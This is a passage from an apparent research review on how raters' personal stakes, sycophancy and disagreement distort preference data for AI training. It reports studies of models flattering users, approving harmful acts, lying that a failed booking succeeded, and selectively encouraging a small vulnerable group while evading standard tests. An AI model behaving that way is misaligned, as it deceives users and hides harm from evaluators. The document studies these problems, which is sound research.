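Several researchers have tried to recover the impartial view by hiding people's roles from them. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked participants to imagine having an equal chance of being any of ten people, one passenger and nine pedestrians. They would have a 90% chance of living if the law made the car swerve and a 10% chance if it made the car stay on course. People who did this exercise later made more utilitarian choices about self-driving car policy, meaning they favored saving the greater number. The researchers attribute this to impartial thinking and report that anchoring, practice with probabilities and taking other people's perspectives cannot explain it.

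Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that participants in the exercise were told to answer from "a purely self-interested perspective". Because nine of the ten roles were on the pedestrians' side, a selfish person would choose to swerve. The description is fair, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. As Bruno and colleagues note, John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who developed the two main versions of the veil of ignorance, also assumed that people behind it choose for themselves. The important result is the later policy choice, which self-interest in the exercise does not obviously explain.

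A better objection is that a more utilitarian policy choice is not necessarily less biased. To show that the veil of ignorance reduces bias, researchers need people with opposing interests. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used such people in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asking younger and older participants who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants opposed favoring the young, but that opposition reversed when the researchers asked which policy they would want if they did not know their own age. The result held in samples of 414 and 1,276 people, and the participants' ages were real rather than assigned for the study.

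Bruno and colleagues compared people's choices with and without a veil. In their scenario a car carries one passenger toward three pedestrians and can do one of three things:

- **Save the most people:** each pedestrian has a 99% chance of surviving and the passenger has 1%.
- **Protect the passenger:** the passenger and one pedestrian have a 99% chance, and the other two pedestrians have 1%.
- **Compromise:** the passenger has a 42% chance, two pedestrians have 38% and the third has 90%.

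Participants chose the most appropriate maneuver three times, with more information each time. First they saw only the four survival chances for each maneuver. Next they saw which chance belonged to whom, but not which person they were. Finally, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were one of the two pedestrians in the most danger.

| What participants knew | Save the most people | Compromise | Protect the passenger |
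|---|---|---|---|
| Survival chances only | 64% | 33% | 4% |
| Everyone's role except their own | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| That they were a pedestrian in danger | 72% | 23% | 5% |

Learning their role pushed passengers and pedestrians 45 points apart in their support for saving the most people. The second row also gives a baseline from people who did not know their role, which the lawsuit experiments mostly lacked. Compared with that baseline, support was 24 points lower among passengers and 20 points higher among pedestrians. Both shifts are about twice the ten points that the lawsuit experiments suggested for a stake, though the stake here was an imagined death rather than a few dollars.

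Choices behind the veil were not simply selfish. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would survive 74.5% of the time if the car saved the most people, 52% if it followed the compromise and 50% if it protected the passenger. The 42% who chose the compromise accepted a much lower chance of survival, apparently to avoid leaving anyone almost certain to die.

In a follow-up with 76 people, Bruno and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios and made every participant a pedestrian. Participants chose to save the most people 26% of the time when it meant that they themselves would die, and 64% of the time when it meant that they would live. Self-protection therefore explains the shift better than any feeling that passengers should bear the risks of their own cars.

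The order of the scenarios seemed to matter too. In the follow-up, which mixed the order, the compromise was more popular and the difference between the two kinds of veil was no longer significant. Bruno and colleagues suspect that people who have already seen a scenario from one position no longer reason as if they were ignorant of it. The follow-up also recruited different people in a different way, which may have affected the results.

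A later section covers experiments that apply the veil to principles for an AI assistant.

### How the question decides which answer becomes data

The sham test and the car surveys create different problems for a developer. In the sham test, the result seems to have changed the judgment itself. Workers who failed may have sincerely believed the algorithm was unfair, so asking them to be fair-minded would probably not produce the rating they would have given if they had passed. Esch and colleagues' question about procedure reduced the effect of the outcome, but most of it remained. A developer would do better to change who rates the algorithm or when they rate it.

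Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents gave a general view when asked which car was more moral, and a personal preference when asked which they would buy. Neither answer is dishonest. As the first section argued, a preference becomes a bias only when the developer needs a judgment on behalf of other people.

Users who give feedback are closer to answering the question about buying, while paid annotators who follow written guidelines on honesty and harm are closer to answering the moral question. But if the screen asks annotators only "Which response do you prefer?", they have to guess which kind of answer the developer wants, and they may not all guess the same.

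A developer could ask raters which used-car advertisement they would use to sell their own car, or which one an assistant should write for sellers in general. Bonnefon and colleagues' evidence suggests that more raters would choose the advertisement that mentions the gearbox fault if asked the second question. That question could still favor sellers, so a better one would ask which advertisement is best for everyone it affects, including the buyer.

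General wording doesn't always produce impartial answers, though. Bruno and colleagues asked for the "most appropriate" maneuver, which sounds like a general question, but people's answers still depended heavily on their role. People may keep to their general views more when they judge a rule for all cars than when they picture themselves in a particular crash, and preference data usually consist of particular cases.

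Training could turn these differences into opposite policies. Suppose a developer trained a system on the choices in the table, starting with equal odds for the three maneuvers and λ at 0.1. The system would choose the compromise about 98% of the time if trained on the passengers' choices, but would almost always save the most people if trained on the pedestrians' choices. It would save the most people about 90% of the time if trained on the choices of people who knew everyone's role except their own.

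Nearly all of these stakes were hypothetical. Nobody in the car surveys bought a car or faced a crash, and Esch and colleagues' participants in the 2025 study knew that the AI's decisions would not affect them. Only the Mechanical Turk workers clearly had reason to believe that they had won or lost something of value. Whether they won or lost shifted their ratings by about 17% of the length of the scale, compared with 21% and 36% for the two kinds of fairness in the German study. Hypothetical stakes therefore do not obviously produce smaller effects than real ones, although the studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. Real buyers might care more about price than about how a car behaves in a very rare accident.

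A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer asking people what they would buy. In Bonnefon and colleagues' last survey, the median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without a regulation requiring it to minimize casualties and 21 with one. The researchers warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. A company that trained an assistant on people's general moral views might likewise build one that people approve of but do not want to use.

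## Chatbot users who reward answers that take their side

When someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel and then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they are rating an answer about their own conduct. They stand to gain validation, so an answer that takes their side may seem better to them than one that recommends an apology. Companies train models on these clicks, so this case is closer to practice than the car surveys or the sham test.

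An assistant should usually serve its user's interests, as the first section argued. But when a user asks who was right in a quarrel, the answer also concerns the other person, who never sees it and cannot rate it.

### How often models approve of what users did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of a user's actions. They counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work, the models approved 47% of the time.

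The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers had ruled against the poster in all of these posts, even though they had heard only the poster's version. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because the researchers chose the posts for those verdicts, the gap does not show how models and strangers differ on disputes in general.

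Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average percentage-point gap, so the relative difference is larger. On general advice, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

### Ratings from people in a dispute

The same team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four forum disputes. In all four, strangers had ruled against the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants did not know the strangers' verdict. Each read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the strangers.

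In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled one of their own real conflicts and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers set the AI to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done. They steered people toward fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts to limit distress, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the approving replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

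| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
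| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the approving AI were about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with approving replies.

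The difference in rated quality is modest, and many people thought well of an AI that criticized them. In the live chat, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen rating of the approving AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the disapproving AI about 59% of the time.

Users also differ from the bargainers in the lawsuit experiments, who formed their views from a fixed file. The chatbot's answer changed what users believed before they rated it. A user who begins a conversation unsure and ends it convinced may sincerely rate the answer as accurate.

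The strangers on the forum had no relationship at risk and ruled against the poster. Participants who took the poster's place preferred the reply that contradicted those strangers. This fits the idea that having a stake distorts ratings, but the strangers judged only the dispute, not the AI's replies, and might have preferred the kinder reply too. To measure the effect of the stake, researchers would need to have the poster, the other party and a stranger rate the same two replies.

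### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, introduced in the first section, shows what can happen when a company relies on users' approval both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight on each one shapes the result. The update added users' clicks to these signals and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account doesn't give the weights, so we don't know how much the clicks contributed.

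Several checks before release failed to stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. If users reward agreement, testing whether they like a model will not reveal that it agrees too much.

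OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and other signals that something was wrong. Those signals included feedback from users, which had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

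Feedback from real users suggests that waiting would help only in some cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or declaring a partner "toxic". Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

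Ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret. For example, some had sent a message the AI wrote and then felt it was not really theirs. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Asking for a rating a week later might reveal regret about a sent message, but not a false belief.

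These data are observational, so they don't show how users would have rated different answers. Users also rated whole conversations, and some may have been grateful for the effort the AI saved them rather than for its approval.

### Recent models and the cost of correcting them

Sycophancy has outlasted the GPT-4o update. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 1,591 disputes, each presented once from each party's point of view. By default, the model cleared both parties of blame in 24.6% of the disputes. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement reduced this only to 19.4%, but had larger effects on other measures. The share of answers that accepted the user's framing of a situation fell from 50% to 20%. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer to a factual question, the share of cases where the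 model still ended up right rose from 60% to 82%.

In an experiment with 200 participants, people liked the corrected model less than the ordinary one. Each person discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version. On a five-point scale, the corrected version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. A company that chose between them by A/B test would probably keep the more sycophantic one.

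Two versions of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to validate the user did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version on respect, satisfaction or trust. Users may therefore stop rewarding extra flattery at some point, although the ordinary version was already agreeable enough that there may have been little left to gain.

Results from one small model are weak evidence of how the largest current models behave. They do show that a developer can reduce sycophancy with a few instructions, and that users' ratings may discourage the developer from doing so.

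### How a mild preference becomes a reward gap

Researchers had found this bias in preference data well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness helped too. Each feature had a small effect, changing an answer's chance by at most about six percentage points.

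Shapira and colleagues explain how a preference this small gets into a reward model. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. Some possible answers agree with it and others correct it, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favor agreement. The bias in those comparisons is

bias = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer in a given pair. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this bias is positive.

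The average log-odds can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually well written. The nine small wins contribute about 0.2 each and the one large loss contributes −2.9, so the average is about −0.11 and the reward model favors correction. Developers therefore have a reason to include a few excellent corrections among the answers that raters compare, since these can outweigh many dull ones.

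How far training shifts the model also depends on how often it agreed before training. The table applies the first section's formula with λ = 0.1, treating agreement and correction as a single pair of answers. The 56% row matches the largest effect of any feature in the 2023 analysis, and the 59% row matches the live-chat ratings.

| How often raters choose the agreeing answer | Trained model agrees, if it began at 1% | If it began at 10% | If it began at 50% |
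|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3% | 27% | 77% |
| 56% | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 59% | 28% | 81% | 97% |

A mild bias in users' ratings poses little risk to a model that almost never agrees with their mistakes. The risk is greater in disputes between people than on questions of fact, because the model has less reason to be confident in either answer.

In the test of public reward models described in the first section, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with the user's mistake scored higher on average than correcting it for 30% to 40% of the questions. Correcting the mistake scored higher on the rest.

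Balancing buyers and sellers could cancel out their biases in the used-car advertisements, but balancing the raters does not help here. Suppose two sisters each describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, and each rewards the answer that blames the other. Their ratings are balanced, but the model learns to blame whoever is absent. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can learn to favor agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue.

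They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common, or about 0.24 in the 56% row. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The developer would also need to detect agreement reliably, which can be hard when an answer endorses a belief only by omission.

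### Finding the few users who reward bad advice

The calculations so far treat all users alike, but a chatbot often has a good deal of information about the person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model learns when only some users reward harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, they trained it toward answers with a thumbs-up and away from answers with a thumbs-down.

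When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model began giving them within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. In another scenario, the booking system failed when the model tried to book a trip. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had worked.

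The researchers then divided the users in the therapy scenario into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority, described in the simulation as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving well with everyone else. It still did so when they were not described as gullible.

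A large pool of disinterested raters offers little protection if the model can recognize the self-interested ones. In a version of the used-car example, 2% of raters are sellers and the rest are disinterested. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, the pooled ratings favor hiding the gearbox fault 40.4% of the time, compared with 40% without sellers, and with λ at 0.1 the trained model still hides it in only about 2% of advertisements. If the model can recognize the sellers, it learns their preference separately and hides the fault for them about 98% of the time.

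Attempts to prevent the harmful behavior had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, though, the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed none.

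The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. It also mixes different reasons for bad feedback. Users in the therapy and politics scenarios rewarded validation, while users with the failed booking gave good ratings because the model had deceived them. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it.

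### Other reasons to prefer agreement

People may reward agreement without being self-interested. Someone who already believes they behaved well will naturally think an answer saying so is more accurate. Participants in the live chat discussed their own conflicts and already had views about them, so we can't tell whether they rewarded agreement because of this belief or because they enjoyed being validated.

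The imagined disputes come closer to isolating the effect of a personal stake, since participants had no history with the people involved and the researchers randomly chose which reply each participant read. But everyone took the poster's side, so there were no opponents or bystanders for comparison. Participants also had nothing real at stake and may simply have answered as they thought the poster would. If a personal stake were the main cause, approval should have raised ratings most in the live chat, where the conflicts were real, but it raised them least there. However, those conflicts were mild, and the formats differed.

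Special trust in AI does not seem to explain why people prefer replies that approve of them. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave higher ratings overall when they thought a person had written it, but approval raised ratings under both labels. Some described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they sincerely thought its judgment was sound.

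Friendliness is not the main cause either. The other experiment with imagined disputes varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, which did not significantly change how people rated its quality. Approval increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. Similarly, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreement from a very friendly AI reduced trust because it seemed fake. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also found that people think well of an AI's excitement but not of its obsequiousness.

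Participants may also have been punishing criticism rather than rewarding approval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) could separate these effects because it compares an AI that supports the user's view with one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, one that challenges the user. Naveed and Fain's results suggest punishment, since disagreement lowered ratings while extra flattery did not raise them. But their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement itself.

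Some raters favor sycophantic answers even when they have no stake in them. In a separate test in 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a message from a user with a mistaken belief and two answers, one that corrected the user and one that agreed persuasively. The workers were not the user and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the mistakes became harder to spot, so ignorance explains their errors better than self-interest does.

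An AI rater can also have this bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that had to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma may have learned this preference in its own training, in which case the bias could still have started with human raters who gained from the answers they rewarded.

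The best evidence that people value validation for its own sake comes from older research on flattery. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), people rate a computer more highly after it flatters them, even when they know the praise is insincere or inaccurate. Believing the computer is right cannot explain those higher ratings. These studies show that the motive exists, but they did not involve disputes, so they don't measure how much it contributes to ratings of advice.

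Developers can act before they know the cause. They could send some disputes to outside raters if users agree to let strangers read them. Before every release, they could also run the test with two versions of each dispute and count how often the model clears both parties, which does not depend on users' approval.

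## Disagreement among raters in preference datasets

Preference datasets contain plenty of disagreement, and some of it might come from raters who have a stake in how an AI system behaves and so choose differently from the others. But an agreement rate can't show why raters disagree, and a stake that all the raters share may even raise that rate.

### How often raters agree

Two raters who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that agreement in early RLHF projects was 76% for OpenAI's annotators and 63% for Anthropic's. The original papers describe agreement slightly differently. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% among the people who labeled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group.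 In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the 63% is how often crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers, not with one another.

Researchers may agree with each other about as often as the labelers they hire do. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about which summary was better 73% of the time, and its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

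Agreement has not clearly improved since then. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

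Some published agreement figures are much higher because developers remove disagreement before calculating them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected at least three ratings for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. They also credit strict recruitment and quality control, but the filtering alone would have raised the figure.

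Agreement is even lower on more subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes, understand the task differently, hold different values or have no settled opinion. They may also have different interests. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes by reading samples of disputed comparisons from both datasets. A disagreement could have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

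| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

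The list does not include the rater's own interests. The researchers inferred causes from the requests and answers, which don't show what a rater stood to gain. Self-interest could also be mistaken for another cause. For example, if a hurried annotator picks the shorter answer to finish sooner, the disagreement would look like a difference in taste about length.

Many disagreements in preference datasets involve no mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a request can have several acceptable answers, so a developer who trains only on the one preferred answer loses the others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation among annotators from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Differences in raters' interests would produce systematic variation, but so would differences in their values.

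When demographic groups rate AI responses differently, it is hard to tell whether the cause is self-interest or a difference in what raters notice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that men rated AI responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did. A woman may have more to lose from an assistant that repeats stereotypes about women, so the gap between men and women could partly reflect self-interest. She may also be better at noticing such stereotypes, which would make her rating more accurate.

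### Raters who disagree with themselves

Individual raters also judge the same comparison differently on different occasions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Even when they had originally called one answer "much better", they preferred it again only 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters' inconsistency.

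Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a real preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the question's wording. They looked for this in two AI training datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate the harmfulness of various requests on a scale of 0 to 100.

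The researchers first compared each person's ratings of similar requests, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. In a larger pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs researchers count.

They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same rater had given different scores to an identical exchange. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases reflected no real opinion and 32% reflected opinions formed on the spot. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings. The researchers based them on their own reading of each exchange, not on the raters' explanations.

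PluriHarms compares ratings of differently worded requests that it treats as equivalent. About 17% of these pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown. But the raters may not have thought the two requests were equivalent, since on average they scored the first one 15 points higher.

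### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random selection of their ratings would. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency was not just random error around a shared view.

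The researchers simulated panels of five raters and report that drawing them only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, this flipped 17 verdicts relative to panels drawn from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Selecting raters for a small panel can therefore change its verdicts, whether the selection favors consistent or inconsistent raters.

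The flipped verdicts are not necessarily better. The ratio treats all variation within a theme as inconsistency, although a theme can include both mild and severe requests. Someone who carefully distinguishes a mild description of animal cruelty from a graphic one could therefore appear less consistent than someone who gives both the maximum score. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove a rating valid, and that nobody yet knows whether this filtering improves a reward model.

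Filtering out inconsistent raters could even increase the influence of raters with a stake. Suppose that sellers make up 25% of the raters in the used-car example, and that they rate consistently because they know what they want. If a filter removes half of the disinterested raters but no sellers, the sellers' share rises to 40%, and the trained model would hide the gearbox fault in 31% of advertisements instead of 12%.

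### Comparing users with outside raters

A user gains from a chatbot's answer in a way that an outside rater does not, so comparing their ratings might show how having a stake affects judgment. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), when outside raters disagreed about how satisfying a conversation had been, the user sided with the minority about a third of the time.

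Outsiders also find it hard to guess what a user would want. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked pairs of annotators which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. The two annotators gave the same answer 47% of the time, or 65% when neither called it a tie.

These differences could come from knowledge rather than self-interest, because users know what they meant and what they had already tried. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed with outsiders' labels. Outsiders demographically similar to the writer recognized a median of 60% of these emotions, compared with 56% for other outsiders. Familiarity seems a better explanation for this gap than self-interest, since none of the outsiders had written the posts.

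*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked 87 people to compare two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, only one of which used personal information about them. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other 42%, and called the rest a tie. When the researchers told the model to personalize as much as possible, preference for the personalized answer fell to 35%. Users therefore do not seem to reward personalization for its own sake, although an answer can use someone's personal details without taking their side in a dispute.

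AI judges chose the personalized answers much more often than users did, even though the judges could see the same personal information. One judge correctly predicted users' clear preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 73% for a reward model trained on users' own choices. Replacing users with outside judges can therefore introduce new errors, even if it removes some bias.

In a better test, users and equally well-informed outsiders would rate the same pairs of chatbot answers. No published study appears to have done this.

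### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared stake

The arithmetic of agreement explains why it is a poor way to detect a stake. If a share s of a large pool of raters chooses answer A in a particular comparison, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is

agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

When the share of raters choosing A, s, is 84%, for instance, agreement is about 73%. Every rater might prefer A but choose B by mistake 16% of the time, or 84% of raters might benefit from A and always choose it while the rest always choose B. The agreement rate is the same in both cases because it depends only on how many raters choose A, whatever their reasons.

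The table applies this to the used-car advertisements, where answer A hides the gearbox fault. In the last row, sellers have a stronger stake, which leads them to choose A 90% of the time.

| Raters | Ratings that favor A | Two raters agree | Trained model hides the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disinterested | 40% | 52% | 2% |
| Half sellers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All sellers | 60% | 52% | 98% |
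| All sellers, stronger stake | 90% | 82% | Over 99% |

Replacing every disinterested rater with a seller reverses the model's behavior but leaves agreement at 52%. With the stronger stake, agreement rises to 82%, which a developer might take as a sign of excellent data.

Removing outliers can make the bias worse. Suppose five people rate the advertisements, and three sellers choose A while the other two raters choose B. A rule that keeps the three ratings that agree most would discard both ratings for B and make the result unanimous for A.

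Developers could learn more by following each rater across many comparisons and checking whether people with the same stake favor the same kinds of answers. They would need to know who the raters were and what they stood to gain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that RLHF datasets usually contain the requests, answers and choices, and often the time of each choice. The datasets identify the rater less reliably, and usually omit workload and past assignments.

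Even a visible pattern can be hard to explain without such records. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI tended to give strong judgments, while those hired through another vendor, Translated, more often called the answers nearly equal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, but the two groups also rated different kinds of requests.

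### An audit for rater distress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related problem. They suspect that annotators who work under prolonged strain, such as those who read a lot of violent material, begin to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If so, training could pass this preference on to the model.

Their audit would give models 200 requests, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation comes before practical help. A model shaped by distressed raters should show the pattern on emotional requests but not on neutral ones.

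Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published only a framework and a plan for a pilot, neither of which they have run on data. The pilot would compare three versions of one open model to check that the measurements work. It could not show that distressed raters caused any pattern in the results, because a company might have made its model comforting on purpose. To test the cause, researchers would need records of individual raters or a controlled experiment.

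One part of the proposal is to check the ratings, given access to them, for changes over a work session and for sudden shifts when a company changes its rules. A developer could adapt this to study stakes by looking for similar shifts when annotators' pay changes, for example from an hourly wage to a fee per comparison. If only some annotators switched, the others' ratings would show whether something else had changed at the same time.

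### Saving effort

Paid raters probably most often gain by saving effort. A company can't see how carefully they read, so it has to encourage care through pay or checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes checking raters with questions whose answers the company already knows.

Some pay rates give annotators almost no reason to read carefully. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one cent to compare the helpfulness and length of two answers. To earn $10 an hour, a worker would need to finish a comparison every 3.6 seconds. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used a different task, annotators took a median of nearly two minutes per comparison. At one cent per comparison, they would have earned about 31 cents an hour.

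Hurried annotators may also take shortcuts that favor one kind of answer, rather than choosing at random. In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who had compared long answers about code called the work exhausting. Several said they had sometimes skimmed the longest answers and relied on simple cues.

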